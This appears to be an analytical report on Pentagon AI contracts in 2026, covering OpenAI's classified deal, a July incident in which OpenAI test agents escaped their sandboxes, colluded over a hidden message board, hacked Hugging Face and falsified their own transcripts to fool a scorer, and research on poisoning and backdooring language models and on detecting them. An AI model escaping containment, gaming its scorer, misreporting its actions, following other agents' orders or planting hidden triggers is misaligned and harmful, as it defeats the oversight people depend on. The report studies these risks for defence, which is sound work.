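Anthropic's two limits mattered so much partly because the Pentagon had no other model on its classified systems in February. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", but he also threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. He then ordered the company to do so for up to six months. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker.

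Michael later called relying on a single model irresponsible, but the Pentagon had created that dependence by letting one model onto its classified networks before clearing an alternative. A fire, a bankruptcy or a serious fault in Claude would have exposed the same dependence even without a dispute over ethics. If the Pentagon had cleared a second model, Anthropic's refusal would have been an inconvenience, and the Pentagon could have used Claude for the work both sides accepted.

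The danger of a sudden loss was smaller than Michael's memo suggested. Because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy, the Pentagon could keep using it while looking for a replacement. The copy would gradually fall behind newer models, and the Pentagon would need help if it found a fault. A contract could deal with both problems by requiring Anthropic to give notice, continue repairs and help with the move to a replacement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

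The Pentagon instead had to replace Claude quickly. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the agreements of 1 May brought in more suppliers. The contractors' trade associations said their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts. The 180-day removal period ended at the beginning of September. In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks Anthropic refuses, which left open other uses.

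Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to an outage or a refusal by any one of them. But each new model has its own faults, which testers must find, and the hurry to replace Claude reduced the Pentagon's leverage over suppliers such as xAI. The exclusion removed a supplier that had told the Pentagon what it would not do, and increased the pressure to accept other suppliers' models before testers had fully examined them.

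The designation did little for Anthropic's own security. Michael's complaints were about the company's control over Claude and its attitude to the Pentagon, so the designation did not require it to protect its weights better or vet its staff more carefully. The designation also did not end the company's contact with the rest of the government, and the government was still willing to use Mythos, Anthropic's most dangerous model, for cyber defence. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos to outside users in April, and according to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", because it can find and repair weaknesses in software.

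Anthropic looks unlikely to supply the Pentagon again, even if it wins in court. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has ruled it out. A victory would mainly matter to Anthropic's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that, until then, contractors who rely on its models for federal work risk breaching their contracts or having to replace the models at short notice.

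## OpenAI's classified contract and the agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI signed its classified contract with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The contract amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement and let the military use the company's models on classified networks. OpenAI said it had secured more safeguards than any earlier supplier of such networks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated machines and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seven weeks later, the Pentagon opened ChatGPT to its staff.

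### What OpenAI says it secured

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after signing the deal, says the company had previously stayed out of classified work because it thought its safeguards were not ready. The statement names three red lines, which bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the deal as "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept.

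The contract language that OpenAI quoted is less absolute. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says that a later change of law or policy would not loosen the limit, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. However, the quoted passage gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, not for "Department policy" in general, so the two sides could disagree about whether later policy changes apply.

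The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version covered only "private information", which left out personal data that agencies can buy from brokers. The new clause, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not signed it. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the clause still leaves room for surveillance that the military calls unintentional.

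OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported that Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained such a provision. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Poulson pointed out that OpenAI already had its contract with Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, when it made the statement. That contract is compatible with the statement because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

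### Who can reach and control the models

The technical and staffing terms matter more for security than the red lines do. OpenAI agreed to run its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. This keeps copies of the weights out of equipment that soldiers could lose or an enemy could capture, though the classified cloud still needs a copy. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons unless they run on the weapons. That is probably right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could choose targets for a weapon that stays connected.

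OpenAI kept "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited requests or answers. OpenAI says it can run and update them to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. They could also help OpenAI notice a spy using a stolen account. But updates need a route into the classified network, and someone with a clearance has to read the alerts. An intruder who took over the update process could weaken the filters or make them block legitimate work.

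OpenAI publicly claims the power to change the filters around a deployed model. The Pentagon signed the contract with OpenAI even though it had objected to this kind of control when it thought Anthropic had it. The White House memorandum later told agencies to prevent material changes that the government had not approved, so OpenAI may have less discretion in practice than its statement suggests.

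Under the amendment, OpenAI's engineers can also go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American operations, to help staff install and use the system. OpenAI says that its safety researchers with clearances will also be "in the loop". People who know the model well could recognise a fault that an officer would take for normal behaviour and tell OpenAI's engineers what to fix. But they would also know the military's plans and the model's weaknesses, so a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit one of them.

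The engineers' presence gives OpenAI more knowledge of how the Pentagon uses its technology than control over it. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over that use, according to CNBC reporting cited by The Intercept. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but it would first have to learn of the violation. An engineer who saw one during a secret operation might not be allowed to describe it to the executives who would decide whether to terminate, because they lack the clearance.

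The section on "System Oversight" might resolve some of this, but the government redacted all of it. It could cover what OpenAI may monitor, what the Pentagon may monitor, or who must report an incident to whom. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in March that OpenAI could do nothing to clarify the deal "except release the contract". The government has a fair reason to hide how it monitors a classified system, since a spy could use the details to avoid detection. Disclosing whether OpenAI must tell the Pentagon when one of its models breaks into something would reveal much less.

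### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's lawsuit also produced an earlier amendment, P00003, in which the Pentagon ordered the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The amendment defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version of P00003.

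OpenAI says it never agreed to that phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing in the released papers marked this one as a draft. When The Intercept asked about it, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

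A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Because he specified "active" contracts, an earlier version could have contained it. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the government redacted its text. The draft explanation is plausible, because negotiators often exchange several versions and a records office can pick the wrong one. Releasing the signed P00003 would settle the matter. Evans's account already confirms that the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse.

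The request was understandable. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is ordinary work for a targeting officer, the model refused. The CDC had run into a similar problem with Claude. A model receives only text, so it can't distinguish an officer from a criminal if both type the same sentence.

But a model that cannot verify that a user is an officer will comply just as readily with someone who has stolen an officer's login, or with a disgruntled employee who has a clearance. An attacker who hides instructions in a document may not even need an account. Refusals are a crude safeguard, but they still work after someone has got past the password.

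The Pentagon can replace some of that protection by limiting sensitive functions to people whose jobs require them, recording what those people do, and having a second person approve dangerous actions. OpenAI's classifiers could also block a request that the model would have answered. Heidy Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", but a model trained to refuse less can still have filters around it. OpenAI's claim that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off" is therefore compatible with a low refusal rate. The risk from such a model would depend on those other controls, and the public contract text reveals little about them.

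### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products, to find out what the models could do. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend the agents to communicate.

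Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI models can do, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

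No human told the agents to do this. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden answers illegitimately. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

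The agents' written reasoning shows that some noticed the problem. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, and a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not reliably distrust goals that came from other agents. This is worrying for military use because an enemy who could put messages where agents read them might be able to give them orders.

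The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. A military customer would rely on similar records to work out what an agent had done on its network.

OpenAI staff had seen early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team closed the gap it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

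Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July started the investigation that, on 20 July, linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says that the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

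Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and their account is unusually well informed because they saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the incident that matters most for judging how well the company protects its weights.

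### Pauses and further incidents

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. It also promised stricter isolation, tighter control over access to weights, and more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to a different incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot.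 On either account, the stricter isolation had not been enough to contain OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Pentagon would therefore not necessarily have avoided the risk by choosing a different supplier.

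### What the government did

Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face incident by 23 July. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

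No Pentagon review, suspension or contract notice in response to the break-ins has become public. Officials may have questioned OpenAI privately, or under the redacted oversight section. In June, a month before the attack, Emil Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The Pentagon has not said whether it thinks OpenAI met that responsibility.

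The Pentagon's most visible decision was to go ahead with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. OpenAI had expected the launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It came on 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its report on the attack. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the product had gone through months of security testing. Nothing public connects the delay to the break-ins, though the Pentagon might have used the extra weeks to look into them. An official told DefenseScoop that the department was "moving at wartime speed".

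The Pentagon also had few specialists to ask questions. The office that runs its responsible-AI programme had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to an October GAO audit described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation that had put CDAO under Michael's office. By April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan. The responsible-AI office does not investigate hacking, so its vacancies cannot fully explain the Pentagon's silence. But its staff would be well placed to ask whether the agents' behaviour in July might appear in a military version.

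The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over what its leaders might do to a future model, but it expanded its use of OpenAI's products after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and into OpenAI's own systems. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had accepted a contract for all lawful purposes, which makes it a more convenient supplier but does not show whether it can control its agents.

There are better reasons to treat the two differently. OpenAI did not intend the attack and published a detailed account of it, and the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of supply-chain risk still concerns what a supplier deliberately does to its product. Designating OpenAI would have been an odd use of the law and would have punished the company for disclosing the attack. But the Pentagon had milder options. It sent Microsoft a letter of concern about the engineers in China without proof of harm, and it could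 have sent OpenAI a similar letter asking for specific fixes.

### Whether the tests bear on military models

A defender of OpenAI can reply that the military does not use the model that led the attack, which was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil mainly helps staff with planning, logistics and administrative documents. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that "the same technology" was now informing military decisions. Her statement obscures a real difference between a model under test and a product with its filters on.

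A released model also took part, which weakens the reply. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the unreleased model. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the break-in methods and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. They played a smaller part and also had reduced safeguards. Still, if the military uses Sol or a close relative of it, security would depend heavily on the filters that OpenAI puts around the model.

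Agents on a classified network, cut off from the internet, would find it much harder to attack an outside company. They could still attack the network they were on, as the July agents did when they took over OpenAI's research cluster. On a military network, they would be among classified files and other people's systems. The risk is small while staff use a model only to draft documents, but it grows if the Pentagon gives agents difficult tasks and broad permissions, which was one purpose of the 2025 agreements.

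The attack is also evidence about OpenAI as an organisation, whichever model caused it. OpenAI runs the safety systems on the Pentagon's classified cloud, yet it failed to connect warnings that its own staff had seen. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation of the message board in late May and the discovery on 20 July of what the agents had done. That is almost twice the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting a new model into use. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, and it may well monitor a military deployment more closely than an internal test.

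## Whether a model in military use can be tampered with

A hostile government might try to tamper with a model before the Pentagon receives it, whereas nobody planted the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker raised the possibility of such tampering in *Mind the Gap* (2024), before the Pentagon signed its first agreements with frontier developers. They argued that commercial models bring weaknesses into military systems that the buyer can neither trace nor remove. Later experiments have supported much of their argument about the danger, but give less support to their remedy.

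### The argument against commercial models

Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then use many people to write examples and rate the model's answers. An enemy could create a backdoor by poisoning the text or recruiting one of these workers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a document.

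Makers of military and safety-critical systems normally have to document every component and step, so that an inspector can check that nobody has compromised any of them. Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that commercial models lack this traceability because nobody can account for all the data and labour that went into them. They also doubt that later repairs would help, since attackers can get round the guardrails that developers add.

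A paper published by the AI Now Institute concludes that it "may be necessary" to keep military AI separate from commercial models. The institute is firmer in its own summary and calls separate systems necessary. The paper proposes that governments require traceability for all military AI, and assess whether models built without commercial sources would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. It also proposes limits on the sale of personal data, on the models trained on it, and on what governments may collect for their own models, because an enemy could extract such data from a commercial model and use it to find and target people.

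The paper concedes that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could see its answers might still extract data from it. AI Now's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) widened the criticism to how developers judge risk. It accuses them of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that favour quick adoption. It calls for commercial models to meet the same assurance standards as other defence systems.

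By 2024 researchers had good evidence that an attacker could get material into a model's training data. They were less sure whether an attacker could realistically add enough to affect a large model.

### Why the number of documents matters

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on poisoning training data up to that time. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This one tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

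The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models were trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

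The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent, that would have required 260 million tokens, or almost 155,000 documents. The table repeats the calculation for each size of model.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
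|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, a developer can't make the attack harder simply by training on more text. The attacker would still need the same 250 documents and would have more places to hide them.

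Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

The experiments covered only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that a commercial model goes through. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. The experiments also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish on cue could leave a commander without a working system at a critical moment, but one that makes the model carry out a hidden command would be far more dangerous.

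### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

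When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the backdoor survived the clean training. The researchers gave the largest model 32 tries at each prompt containing a trigger. If the trigger could occur naturally in the victim's own files, the model issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The figure was only 10.5 per cent for a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to get the agent to read. On a standard set of prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

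The experiment suggests that it takes much more poisoned data to make an agent act harmfully than to make a model produce gibberish, so these results do not mean that 250 documents can take over an agent. In this study, 0.1 per cent of the data is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent, in a single training run. Even so, that rate might satisfy an attacker who can target thousands of agents.

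It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their attack worked better as models grew, with its success rate rising from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but later training on clean data cut this to 2.6 points. More of the effect survived in smaller models. The results may differ because a slight preference is easier to train away than a specific rule. Neither group tested a model close in size to those the Pentagon buys.

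Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set through comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. About 72 per cent of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the data filters. An attempt to plant a comment on a random page would therefore have about a 0.13 per cent chance of success. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which they think automated commenting could manage. They simulated the attack using one publicly available set of filters, so a frontier developer with better filters might stop more of it.

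Some people are already trying a cruder version. Poison Fountain, a public service that opened in December 2025, gives faulty text and code to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 322 audited documents from the service contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic. Degrading a model in this way probably takes far more material than planting a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the general decline in a model's quality depends on the share of its data that is poisoned.

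### Finding a backdoor

A tester who only asks a model questions could find a backdoor's trigger only by chance, so researchers have developed ways of looking inside the model. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and it did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code.

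Other methods show promise on small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method did worse against an attacker who had prepared for it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found words close to a known trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector could still use such words to decide where to look next.

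A customer can also monitor a model's internal signals while it runs. In controlled experiments, such monitors made very few errors in distinguishing normal behaviour from a backdoor about to act. But a monitor can miss a backdoor if it checks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers had built in a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French. After the trigger, the model's internal signals still looked English through most of its later layers, so a monitor checking for French there would have missed the switch.

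This research weakens the claim that a buyer cannot find or remove a planted fault, but does not refute it. The scanners and monitors need access to the weights or the model's internal workings. If the contract allowed it, inspectors could scan the copy already on a classified network without making another. A defence buyer could then get a better check than most commercial customers do, and a developer that learned of a backdoor could repair its public model too.

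### From the training data to a classified server

Someone could tamper with a model at several stages before it reaches a soldier, and different people have the opportunity at each stage.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What might reveal it | Whether an isolated military network helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | Anyone who publishes on the web; staff who choose the sources | Records of where each text came from; filters | No |
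| First training | Developer's staff; an intruder on its network | Access logs; a comparison of the data used with the data approved | No |
| Later training | Contractors who write examples or rate answers; staff; the developer itself | A second reviewer; scans of the weights | No |
| Fine-tuning on military data | Cleared staff; whoever wrote the documents | A second reviewer; a comparison with the earlier version | It keeps outsiders away if the work happens inside the network |
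| Delivery | An intruder; an employee of the developer or an intermediary | A digital signature | Only partly, because the file must enter the network |
| Use | Administrators; authors of documents that the model reads | Logs; repeated signature checks; monitoring of the model's actions | It blocks remote changes and most theft |

An outsider has to get past the developer's filters and can't be sure which documents the developer will use. An employee with access to the training data could add a few hundred documents after the filters have run. The experiments by Souly and colleagues therefore give developers more reason to vet their staff and have a second person approve changes to the data. The developer has the easiest access, which is why the Pentagon raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation in its dispute with Anthropic.

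A digital signature lets the military check that the file it received is identical to the one the developer approved. This would detect changes an intermediary made to the weights on the way, but not a backdoor inserted before signing, because the signed file would already contain it.

Cutting the network off from the internet would stop some attacks even if the weights were already compromised. The backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues made the agent fetch a program from the attacker's website, which an agent on a closed network could not reach. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes agents secretly send data out while the user sees a normal reply. On a closed network, that data could not get out.

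A compromised model on a closed network could still delete files, produce gibberish or give a false answer. The trigger could also reach it there. In the SilentCall experiment the trigger was a date, and computers on closed networks still keep the date. An intelligence analyst might also give the model an intercepted message or captured document in which the enemy had planted the trigger.

Closed networks also need some way to receive new documents and model updates. Khlaaf told TIME, in a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduces, that "sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure" and that the one in OpenAI's July tests was not truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. The Pentagon guards its classified networks much more strictly than OpenAI guarded that test, but it still has to inspect whatever it lets in. Isolation can also delay the discovery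 and repair of a fault, because the developer may not see the model behaving oddly and cannot fix it remotely.

### What a buyer can do about it

The Pentagon could keep one version of a model for longer. Testers would then have time to examine it, and nobody could introduce a new fault through an update. But the model would keep any backdoor it already had, and keeping it longer would conflict with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

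Using several suppliers would help if only one model were compromised, since officers could compare its answers with those of another. But developers may train on the same web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies all the text in some widely used open training sets, and frontier developers do not usually disclose exactly what they use. The same planted documents could therefore affect more than one supplier's model, so a second model would be a useful but not fully independent check on an important decision.

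Selecting training data more carefully would make it harder for an outsider to poison a model. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments differently from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to spot suspicious additions. They also found that having a model rewrite the training text removed some crude kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because a small amount may be enough.

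Khlaaf and her co-authors go further and want governments to consider building military models without commercial sources. Such a model would be much less exposed to anonymous text from the web, and the government could keep a full record of its data. But it would probably be less capable if its makers had much less text to train it on. Insiders could still tamper with it, because a few hundred documents might poison a small, carefully selected collection as easily as a large one. Khlaaf and her co-authors also demand traceability, which is easier to defend than complete separation. A developer could keep records of its sources and of everyone who changed the data, and let cleared inspectors examine the records, while still selling the same model to the public.

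All this evidence about backdoors comes from experiments in which Souly, Hu, Graf and their colleagues poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. It shows what an attacker could do, but not that any government has tampered with a military model. Rejecting every commercial model on this basis would be unreasonable. But a long period without a discovered attack would offer little reassurance, since a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

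Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do than to guarantee clean training data. They recommend giving the agent only the permissions it needs, checking its commands before they run, and asking a person to approve the risky ones. These precautions work even if nobody knows the backdoor exists, and they would have limited the damage from OpenAI's agents in July. They do less for a model that only gives advice, because an officer can approve a bad recommendation without realising someone planted it. The officer needs other evidence to check the recommendation against and enough time to do so.

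## Whether military ties make a developer a target

A military contract might give an enemy another reason to spy on a developer, sabotage its systems or, in wartime, bomb the data centres it uses. The clearest evidence comes from Iran's 2026 attacks on data centres in the Persian Gulf that belonged to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Iran cited Amazon's support for the American military, though it may have had other motives. The known attempts to spy on frontier developers or copy their models show little sign of having been motivated by military work.

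### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 2 March, AWS confirmed the hits and said that a nearby drone strike had also damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The outages affected banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

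More attacks on Bahrain followed. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that AWS confirmed a new disruption there on 24 March. The evidence for a strike on 1 April is less direct. News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026) attributes the claim to one unnamed Financial Times source, while Bahrain's interior ministry said only that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility. But AWS later acknowledged that a second cluster of its Bahrain data centres had failed in April, taking its whole service there offline.

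In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE clusters. AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a single cluster, but the damage in Bahrain had spread to more than one. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

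In July Iran said it had hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that Bloomberg checked Iran's photographs against European satellite images and found damage at both sites, but the images did not show how much. One site was a local telecoms company's data centre that housed AWS equipment. Amazon declined to comment. Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai in April, but News Ghana, which reported the claim, cited no other source.

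### Why Iran chose them

After the March strikes, Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain data centre "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AWS would not comment on the claim. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards again blamed Amazon's support for American military operations, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

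Amazon is one of four providers under the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, and it hosts Maven, the Palantir system through which Claude became available on classified networks. News organisations reported that American forces had used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the Iran campaign.

But there is no public evidence that the damaged buildings did any of this work. American rules require cloud companies to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. The military might still have used the buildings to run AI, since a nearby data centre can return results faster than a distant one. However, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considered it "highly unlikely" that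 Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggested other motives. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, hurt American technology companies and disrupted ordinary people's lives. Iran could achieve this even if the buildings held only bank records and food orders.

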